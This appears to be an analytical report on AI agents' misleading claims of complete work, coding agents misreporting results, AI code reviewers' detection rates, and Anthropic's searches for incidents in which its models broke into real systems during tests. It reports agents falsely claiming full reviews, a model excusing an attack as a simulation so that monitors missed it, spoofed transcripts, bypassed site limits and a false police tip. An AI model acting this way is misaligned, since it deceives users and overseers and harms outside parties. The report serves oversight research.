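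Agents that didn't mention what they had left unread often wrote sentences that were true but likely to mislead. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and the agent had seen text from only 136 of the modules. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 proofs against the minutes of a seminar, but it had looked at only 21 of the proofs.

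Other agents admitted that they had not read everything. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the number it had read in each subfolder, and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

| Verdict | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 366 | 32.1% | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
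| Gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Gap left out | 213 | 18.7% | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Complete review falsely claimed | 409 | 35.9% | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report on such a run misleading if the agent either didn't mention the gap or falsely claimed a complete review. By that standard, 622 of the 774 reports (80.4%) were misleading. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

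A rater who penalised only explicit false claims would get a very different ranking. xAI's Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest rate of any model. In another 54, it did not mention that the review was incomplete, so 75.6% of its reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its incomplete runs and falsely claimed a complete review in the other 36.

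More capable models within a family weren't more honest about unfinished reviews. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Smyth and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training causes these false claims, because a grader who sees only the final report may reward a claim of completeness and mark down an honest admission. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by o3, one of its earlier models, and reported reducing them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

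### Is the test fair to the agents?

The threshold for touching a file is lenient: an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for the whole file, and a claim to have read it in full did not count as false. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and its claim to have read all 240 was not counted as false. Across all runs, 32.1% touched every file, but only 19.3% read every line that the program could track. Under a stricter threshold, all 409 false claims would still count as false, and there would probably be more.

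The rule gives less credit to agents that search. If an agent searches every file for a dangerous command and finds no matches, the search prints no lines from those files, so they count as untouched even though the agent has learned something about each of them. A good reviewer may well read the riskiest files closely and search the rest.

An agent may have good reason to leave some files unopened, but that doesn't justify claiming to have read them, because the agent can describe selective reading in a sentence. During one release check, Claude Opus 5 read about 100 files in full and searched the remaining 120 or so for four kinds of problem. It told the user this, and the judge counted the report as an admission even though the agent had never opened 54 of the files.

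The defence is stronger for the 213 runs in which the agent didn't mention the gap in its coverage. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra touched 75 of the 100 files, including all four that contained planted defects, and listed the areas it had covered without claiming to have read everything. Some users would find that acceptable, but the prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, so it seems reasonable to expect it to mention the other 25 files. If a reader disagrees and drops all 213 runs from the misleading total, the explicit false claims still make up 52.8% of incomplete runs.

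Using a model as the judge is a bigger weakness. Smyth and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each of the 774 incomplete runs, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed a complete review or only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the researchers report no comparison with human verdicts. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, might also treat other Anthropic models differently from their competitors.

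A bad judge would do limited damage, though, because it did not determine which files the agent had accessed. It only interpreted the wording of the report, and a sentence such as "I read all 221 modules" has little ambiguity.

The 80.4% figure comes from only five tasks and is not an estimate for reviews in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus. They made the folders large and spread the evidence for defects across files, partly because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler tasks.

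### Did overclaiming agents miss more because they read less?

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, so the first comparison may not mean that overclaiming goes with careless reviewing. The proof task accounts for part of their higher rate, because agents admitted gaps more often there and its defects were harder to spot.

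Most of the misses occurred because the agent hadn't read enough. For each defect, the researchers had recorded every line a reviewer needs to see to identify it. The agent reported 83.2% of defects when it had seen all those lines and 1.8% when any were missing. Together with the overall miss rate, these figures imply that the agent hadn't seen all the necessary lines in about four out of five misses.

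The comparison still mixes different models and tasks, so Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied how much the agents read. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same five tasks. The instructions required the agent to use subagents in half of the 1,200 runs and forbade them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
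| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete runs with an admitted gap | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 276 | 183 |

With subagents, the agents read more and found more defects. Because the researchers decided which runs used subagents, this is better evidence that low coverage causes missed defects than a comparison between agents that happened to read different amounts. The extra reading may not explain the whole gain, since each subagent also had a smaller job and could perhaps give it more attention.

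The number of misleading reports fell by a third, but only because fewer reviews were incomplete. Among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and agents almost stopped admitting that a review was incomplete. One possible reason is that the main agent relies on what its subagents tell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

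The false claim keeps the user from learning that the agent skipped files, though it doesn't cause the missed defects. A user who believes that an agent read all 240 proofs, when it read only 74, has no reason to ask someone to read the rest.

### Misreports in everyday work

Agents also misreport their work to real users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. It used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it had failed.

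That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of problems fell. The growth may partly reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which misreported their work in a larger share of episodes. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line agents and agents built into code editors separately, the rise was no longer statistically significant in either group.

These figures include only misreports that a developer noticed and objected to. This is a serious limitation for false reassurances, because a developer who believes everything is fine has little reason to check.

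A random sample of reports avoids this problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 435 work reports from *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it, and counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or could not fully support it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57 of those.

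Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to study what kinds of false claim agents make. The agent had admitted that each claim was wrong or unsupported after a user challenged it. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a default limit and promised more search results, but the search page set its own limit |
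| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one component for silent audio without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent claimed that a set of changes included its fix, although a developer had merged them an hour before the fix existed |

Several of these claims were false assurances that nothing was wrong. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". That left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported that the code was "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same summary when it has found problems, and the filter had removed the lines that would have listed them, so the filtered output was no evidence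 that the code was clean.

Another agent sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". It had run a health check, but on the previous version, which was still running. A third agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

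In all these cases the agent had actually run a check and got a result, so a rater who looked only for signs of activity in the transcript would have found them. But the agent then made a broader claim about the code or the service than that result supported.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection, SWE-chat. A misleading claim counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as hiding that code already in use was untested. A wrong claim did not count as severe if the agent seemed to believe it and had some basis for doing so. The 37.24% figure is much higher because it includes unsupported claims of any size, whatever the agent believed. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that most unfaithful claims are careless or minor rather than flagrant.

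The study also has a rule that a caveat excuses a gap only if it names that gap. Saying "Everything's working — let me know if you hit issues" doesn't excuse an agent for never running the tests, but saying that it couldn't test the browser interface does excuse it for leaving that interface untested.

### Checking the claim against the record

Yang and colleagues also built a detector for unfaithful claims. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the agent's report and the record of the work that led up to it. The model splits the report into checkable claims and compares each one with the record, using the categories above as a guide to what can go wrong. The input excludes everything that happened after the report, so a user's later complaint can't affect the result.

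The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | Detector | Same model with a simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims it wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

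In the formula for clean reports, the detector has a detection rate of 0.87 and a false alarm rate of 0.02. The published rates imply that about one in five claims was unfaithful. If the detector does not flag a claim, the chance that it is unfaithful drops to about 3%, compared with about 10% after the simple question.

These results may make the detector look somewhat better than it is. The same team built the detector and decided which claims were unfaithful, and they acknowledge that the detector and their labels may share errors. Some disagreements also depend on how much proof a rater expects. In one report, an agent stated that an installation command had created a file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before and the command had succeeded. The detector flagged it because the agent never confirmed that the file was there.

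Raters can check a claim to have read every file without knowing whether the files contain defects. In each of the 1,140 runs in OverclaimBench, a program used the transcript to identify which files the agent had touched. But to measure how many defects the agents missed, the researchers had to plant them first.

A transcript can't show whether a model read a file carefully, though. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing one of the faulty proofs and asked it for the usual sign-off. In some runs the model approved the proof. It described the faulty step in corrected form, as if the file contained the standard argument, and said that it had checked the proof line by line and that every step had a justification. Only the faulty step lacked one. The transcript would have confirmed that the model had opened the file, so a rater could have discovered the mistake only by reading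 the proof.

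## AI code reviewers tested on code with known defects

A reviewer that reads every line can still miss a defect. Researchers have measured how often AI reviewers miss defects by testing them on code with known defects.

### Bugs traced back to their origin

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, collected known defects from the history of open-source Python projects. They started with the bug reports and fixes in SWE-bench and traced each bug back to the pull request that introduced it. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that others can review before it is added to the project. The AI reviewer gets the original pull request and has to find the bug that people later discovered in it.

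One of the bugs comes from Django, a framework for building websites. When Django turned a web address into a link, it had to leave out any punctuation at the end. It used a decoded copy of the address to work out where to cut, but then cut the encoded original, which left stray characters beside the link when the two differed in length.

The researchers used a language model to discard changes that weren't bug fixes, and dropped bugs they couldn't trace to exactly one pull request. That left 584 of 2,294 candidates. All the published detection rates come from a subset of 174, drawn from bug reports that people had validated.

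They tested four models in two set-ups. In one, the model reviewed the pull request once, and in the other it also criticised and revised its own review. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google. Three further models acted as judges and decided whether each comment named the known bug, made some other useful point or was noise. These are some of the results, averaged over the judges:

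| Reviewer | Known bugs detected | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, revising its review | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, revising its review | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single review | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B, revising its review | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single review | 7.1% | 53.3% |

Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. Even a developer who has learned to trust its comments therefore has no reason to assume that code is free of bugs when the tool doesn't comment. The judges' estimates of how often its comments were useful ranged from 58.1% to 98.1%, but their estimates of its detection rate ranged only from 7.5% to 8.6%.

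These rates cover only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. A pull request may contain others. If the AI reviewer spots one, the judges can count its comment as useful but not as a detection. If it misses one, nobody knows that it missed anything. The known bugs may not be typical either. They got into the projects despite whatever review took place, so they may be harder to spot than bugs that reviewers catch straight away.

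### What silence from these reviewers is worth

With the same 40% prior as before and no false alarms, Bayes' formula gives about a 31% chance of a defect when a reviewer that detects a third of the defects reports nothing. When Gemini Code Assist reports nothing, the chance is still about 38%.

A reviewer that reads every file and notices a third of the defects therefore scores no higher than one that opens a third of the files and catches every defect in them.

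"Silence" here means that the review didn't mention the defect, though it may have made many other comments. GPT-5.2 wrote about nine comments per pull request when it revised its reviews, so a rater would probably see few empty ones. Because every pull request in the benchmark contains a known bug, the results include no false alarm rate. Assuming that rate is zero favors the reviewers most. If Gemini Code Assist also reported a defect in 8.1% of sound pull requests, a rater could learn nothing from its silence.

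### Reviewers that could run the code

None of the eight set-ups that Pereira and colleagues built could run code or use other tools, which is a handicap. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) removed this handicap in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested three Claude 5.5 models from Anthropic (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) on 90 patches that AI agents had written to fix reported bugs in Django. Every patch had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. A stricter set of tests caught 52 of these, and a later check against the official fixes exposed the other three.

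The reviewer saw the bug report, the code and the patch, but not the scoring tests or the official fix. It had no internet access, though it could write and run its own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. That made 810 reviews. The last column below applies Bayes' formula with the same 40% prior, this time with a measured false alarm rate:

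| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Chance that an accepted patch is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 2 | 32% |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 2 | 25% |
| Opus, high | 25 | 2 | 24% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 2 | 32% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 | 3 | 30% |
| Sonnet, high | 27 | 3 | 26% |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 2 | 36% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 | 7 | 35% |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 | 28% |

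More effort helped every model, but even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. A 40% prior is also high for this kind of code, since Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the usual tests are wrong. At that rate, a patch that Opus accepts at high effort still has about a 9% chance of being wrong.

At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any reasoning before its answer, and six of those approvals were wrong. Whenever a model skipped its reasoning in this way, it approved the patch. A second review by the same model may not add much, since Opus changed none of its verdicts when it reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort.

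The evidence is strongest for Opus, because the researchers registered their hypotheses for it before collecting any data. All the patches come from one project. Two of the three researchers belong to Trust My Bot, a project that uses AI reviews to decide which code to accept, but the results do little to promote such a product.

The bigger doubt is whether the 55 patches counted as wrong were in fact wrong. A model that examined them afterwards judged that for 32 of them, the bug report may not require the behaviour that the stricter tests check. It found a clear requirement for only six, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six. The true detection rate may therefore be well above the one in the table, but six patches are too few to estimate it.

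### Approvals that mention the defect

Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved wrong patches 290 times. In 111 of these approvals, the reviewer's written feedback included the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it included a partial description of that defect. Haiku at high effort approved 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of those reviews.

In these cases the model's review mentioned the problem but still approved the patch. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and given the doubts about the tests, some of these approvals may have been right. But a rater who reads only the verdict will treat them like the 106 approvals that raised no concern, even though a developer could use the concerns to decide where to look.

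The rejections were much easier to check. Of the 232, 216 (93%) included a reproduction that a rater can rerun, either a concrete input with its output or a command with its result.

Reproducing a defect doesn't prove that the patch should be rejected, though. In 27 of the rejections, the patch was correct by the researchers' labels. In 18 of those, the reviewer had described a real defect that the official fix also has, and in only one had it described a defect that does not occur. Running the reproduction again would not have exposed most of these false alarms, because the behaviour was real and the dispute was about whether it counted against the patch. Claude models sorted all these reviews, and no person checked the results.

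### Correct code that reviewers rejected

False alarms were rare in that experiment, but other tests have produced many more. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of circuit designs in Verilog, a hardware description language. Both designs in a pair were written to the same specification, but one was correct and the other had a bug confirmed by simulation. The model saw one design at a time and had to judge it without running it.

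Across all models, reviewers accepted a buggy design 59 times and rejected a correct one 325 times. More than half of the missed bugs came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Reviewers rejected correct designs because they misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to constructs the language allows.

Some models also gave their verdict before their reasons and then contradicted it. Gemma 4 declared one design correct, then explained that it computed the wrong function and was buggy. When Mahmud had the models write their reasons first, all 15 of these contradictions disappeared, and the accuracy of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rose from 70% to 86%.

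Most of these models missed less than 4% of the bugs, whereas the best reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* missed two thirds. The tasks are very different, and a detection rate measured on one kind of code is a poor guide to the rate on another. The circuit designs had at most 134 lines and came with a specification, and many of the correct versions may have been in the models' training data. A pull request can change many files, and the reviewer has to work out what the code should do.

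Testing with planted defects can make a reviewer's "no bugs found" look more reliable than it is. For 42 of the circuits, Mahmud had both a real bug, which a model introduced when writing the design, and a planted defect, made by changing a single operator or value. The reviewers missed the real bugs 28 times out of 504, but the planted ones only 9 times out of 504.

Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that the wording of the request can change how often a model rejects correct code. They gave five models correct and buggy versions of short programs. In one collection, GPT-4o, now an old model, accepted 19 buggy programs and rejected 184 correct ones when they asked only whether each program met its requirement. When they also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it accepted almost no buggy programs but rejected 451 of the correct ones, about 88%.

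They corrected many of these mistakes automatically. Whenever a model rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on a set of tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or made things worse, they overturned the rejection. For GPT-4o on the same collection, this cut the share of correct programs rejected from 88.7% to 40.0%, while the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0% to 0.4%. The method can't catch missed bugs, because a model that approves a program offers no fix to test.

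### A reviewer that flags more

A reviewer that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its rejections are useless because they don't depend on the code. Real reviewers can also raise their detection rate by flagging more code, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is good at telling defective code from sound code.

What a clean report is worth depends on how often defective code gets one compared with sound code:

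(1 − r) / (1 − f)

Here r is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The odds of a defect after a clean report are the odds before the review multiplied by this ratio. A clean report rules the defect out if the ratio is 0 and leaves the odds unchanged if it is 1.

Haiku's detection rate on the Django patches rose from 22% at low effort to 36% at medium effort. But its false alarms also rose, from 2 to 7, so the ratio only fell from 0.83 to 0.80. A developer who looked only at the detection rate would see a large improvement, even though the risk in an accepted patch fell by just one percentage point.

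Clean reports can be good evidence even from a reviewer that often flags correct work. On the circuit designs, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%. If the prior probability that a design has a bug is 40%, a clean report from either model lowers it to 2% to 3%. But GPT-4.1 cleared only 41% of the correct designs, compared with 98% for Haiku, so engineers using GPT-4.1 would have to recheck far more correct designs.

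If a reviewer clears defective code more often than sound code, its clean report should make a rater more worried. In one of Jin and Chen's tests, the small model Llama 3.1 8B approved 12 of 40 buggy programs and 9 of 40 correct ones. If those rates were accurate, its approval would raise the chance of a bug from 40% to 47%. The difference was probably noise, since another run with the same request approved 7 buggy programs and 12 correct ones. A rater therefore needs to test a reasonable number of both defective and sound programs before trusting either rate.

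### Bugs that stay in real projects for years

The tests so far gave the reviewer a single change or a short program. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on ten models search whole projects. The agents searched 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The researchers had collected 2,457 bugs that were already in those versions and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

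When the researchers asked an agent to audit a whole project, it reported a few bugs and found less than 1% of the known ones. They got much better results by splitting each project into small groups of files and running a separate search on each, but the best run still found only 20.8% of the known bugs.

Runs that reported more bugs also found more of the known ones, with a correlation of 0.94. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from low to high effort, its findings rose from 3,903 to 8,285 and its detection rate rose from 11.4% to 20.8%. The share of its findings that matched a known bug fell slightly, from 7.5% to 6.7%.

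Most of the findings that matched no known bug were real bugs too, so those last figures do not mean that more than 90% of findings were false alarms. A panel of models checked 100 findings from each of nine models by trying to demonstrate each reported bug on the old code. It confirmed 84% of those that matched no known bug. The researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and they agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings where both reached a conclusion.

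The maintainers had not fixed these bugs, either because they didn't know about them or had more pressing work. Paina and colleagues estimate from the pace of past fixes that more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would stay unfixed for at least ten years. They extrapolated from a trend measured over 18 months, so the estimate is rough.

Even without that estimate, the claim "this project has no bugs" was almost certainly false for all 20 projects. Each contained at least three bugs that its maintainers later fixed, and the average project had 123. Checks of these records suggest that about one in ten bugs was listed in error, which is too few to change the conclusion. A rater who reads "no bugs" in a report on a project of any size can assume that the claim is false as stated.

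A second agent may not help much, because agents tend to find the same bugs. Within a given type of bug, the bugs found by separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the bugs the maintainers fixed.

The agents were also better suited to some types of bug than others. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 19% of what they reported but only 10% of what maintainers fixed. Failures to handle some kinds of valid input made up 8% of what the agents reported and 18% of what maintainers fixed. A clean report from these agents is therefore probably better evidence that the code calculates and compares correctly than that it handles all valid input.

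Detection rates also vary with severity. In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5-mini detected 48.8% of high-severity bugs but only 26.0% of medium-severity ones when it revised its review. If the prior probability of each kind of bug were 40% and the model raised no false alarms, a review that reported no bugs would lower the probability of a high-severity bug to about 25% and of a medium-severity one to about 33%.

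"I found no bug that loses a customer's data" is a more useful report than "I found no bugs" because it may well be true even in a project with a hundred smaller faults. Someone can also test the reviewer on known data-loss bugs and measure how often it misses them.

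## Anthropic's search of its own test records for break-ins

Anthropic searched its records for tests in which one of its models broke into a real organisation's computers. In September 2026 it reported no cases as serious as the four it already knew about. The report did not cover less serious cases, and an earlier search had missed one of the four.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and identified three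 incidents across six runs.

In all three cases, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application.

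The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach noticed anything until July, so the lack of complaints was poor evidence that the tests were safe.

Anthropic said in July that its post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the details if they changed. It did not claim that its list was complete, but a reader could easily have assumed that the 141,006 runs were all the cybersecurity runs with possible internet access, because such an exact figure looks like a full count.

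Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August and considered its reply insufficient. In a second letter, on 2 September, he listed what the company had not fully answered. He asked what time period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and "whether Anthropic can now affirm that these three incidents are the only ones".

Anthropic could answer the first part from its records, but searching transcripts could never justify a plain yes to the second. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Those logs could show an outside connection even in a run that everyone believed was offline.

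### The set of transcripts that the first search missed

A week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, three months before what had been thought to be the earliest case. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. It then broke into a third party's machine and continued until it used up its budget.

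A search of records can miss an incident because it left out the relevant record, which is a gap in scope, or because the searchers examined the record but didn't recognise the incident, which is a missed detection. The two need different remedies, because even a better reader can't find an incident in a transcript it isn't given.

The first search left out a set of transcripts from runs that had also been online. Anthropic says it used an "agentic search", meaning one done by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and identified the January break-in when it scanned them.

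It seems that the scan could detect a break-in when it was given the right transcript, and that the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to scan. Choosing them is also a search with its own detection rate. A person or agent had to identify the runs that could reach the internet, and missed some.

The chance that a search finds an incident is the chance that it includes the incident's record, multiplied by the chance that the reader recognises the incident in that record. The July search included three of the four incidents known today, and the reader recognised all three, so the search found 75% of them. Reading the same 141,006 transcripts more carefully would not have raised that figure, because the fourth incident was not among them.

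### A search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched a collection about 3,400 times as large. It went through four steps:

1. It gathered roughly 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many non-cybersecurity tests, training environments and logs from subagents.
2. It scanned all of them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and web addresses.
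3. It had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged, about 1.9% of the total.
4. It compared the results with what it already knew. The search had found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

The first two steps were a sensible response to the July mistake. Anthropic searched the transcripts for traces of the internet instead of relying on an earlier judgment about which runs had been online. A model that attacks a real website will almost always leave an address in its commands or their output.

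The size of the collection can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. A model can break into an outside system only if it can reach one, and most of the 481 million transcripts may come from runs that never could. Adding millions of offline runs makes the search sound more thorough but no more likely to find an incident.

Each step can also lose incidents that later steps cannot recover. Suppose the collection contains 95% of all incidents, the first scan flags 95% of those, and Claude recognises 95% of the flagged incidents. The search then catches about 86% of all incidents and misses about one in seven. Anthropic's real rates may be higher or lower.

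### What finding the four again proves

*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (Stan, 2026) describes the search as the way Anthropic identified the four cases, but Anthropic says it had already found all of them. Finding four unknown incidents would have shown that the search could detect incidents Anthropic didn't already know about, but it found no new ones of comparable severity.

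The search found the four known incidents again, which rules out some serious faults. It would have missed them if the first scan had been broken or if Claude had dismissed every transcript as a simulation. So its detection rate for incidents like these is above zero, which is more than a rater can assume about most clean reports.

But four is a small number, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four again one time in 16. By the 5% convention used for software tests, finding four out of four rules out only detection rates below about 47%.

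Even that figure assumes that the four are a fair sample of all incidents, and they aren't. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same partner, in runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work. They are also probably easier to detect than incidents that nobody has found. And Anthropic set up the larger search after it knew what the four looked like. Claude might find it much harder to recognise an incident in a ten-minute office task with no mention of flags or targets.

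Known cases are even less useful for testing whether a search covered enough records. If Anthropic had repeated its July search on the same 141,006 runs, it would presumably have found all three of its incidents again, a perfect score, but it would still have missed the January break-in, which was not in those runs.

### Transcripts that can mislead their readers

Anthropic's own experiments show that this kind of search can miss incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. That model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

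Claude did pick out the Mythos 5 incident in the larger search, so the excuse in that transcript didn't mislead it. It may still have accepted the same excuse in another model's transcript.

Anthropic had itself put too much trust in what the models wrote about their situation. Largely on that basis, in July it gave the models' behaviour a kind of clean report, describing the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test.

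By September Anthropic had studied the same runs more closely. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. Anthropic had the records from the start, so this was a missed detection, though of misaligned reasoning rather than a break-in.

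Transcripts can also be falsified. METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its own incidents. But if a model did falsify its record, Anthropic could include the transcript in its search, have Claude read it carefully and still miss the break-in.

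### The less severe cases

On 9 October, a month after the clean report, Anthropic published another set of cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal tests.

The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* gives several examples. When a scientific tool on a university's website returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in one of its scripts and used it to run commands on the university's server. Other models used access tokens to retrieve information normally available only for a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

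In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but did not forbid submitting forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

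Anthropic said that the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world impact and were substantially less severe than the four break-ins. If so, they don't contradict the September report, which ruled out only cases of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic's assessment is easy to accept for the police tip, since the model didn't break into anything.

The university server case is harder to dismiss because a model exploited a flaw to run commands on someone else's machine, which sounds a lot like the earlier incidents. Anthropic can fairly call it less severe if severity means the harm done, but the difference looks smaller if severity means the kind of action the model would take. The September sentence doesn't define severity, and Anthropic, which wrote it, also decides which cases count.

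The police tip also raises a question about the search. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. Anthropic therefore published its clean report almost eight weeks after the tip was sent and 19 days before discovering it.

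If the run was among the 481 million transcripts, the first scan should have flagged it, because the model was working on live websites. Claude would then have read it and passed over it, perhaps because it was looking for something worse. If the run wasn't in the collection, the search had another gap in scope. Outsiders can't tell from the September sentence which happened. A count of the lesser cases the search found would have helped.

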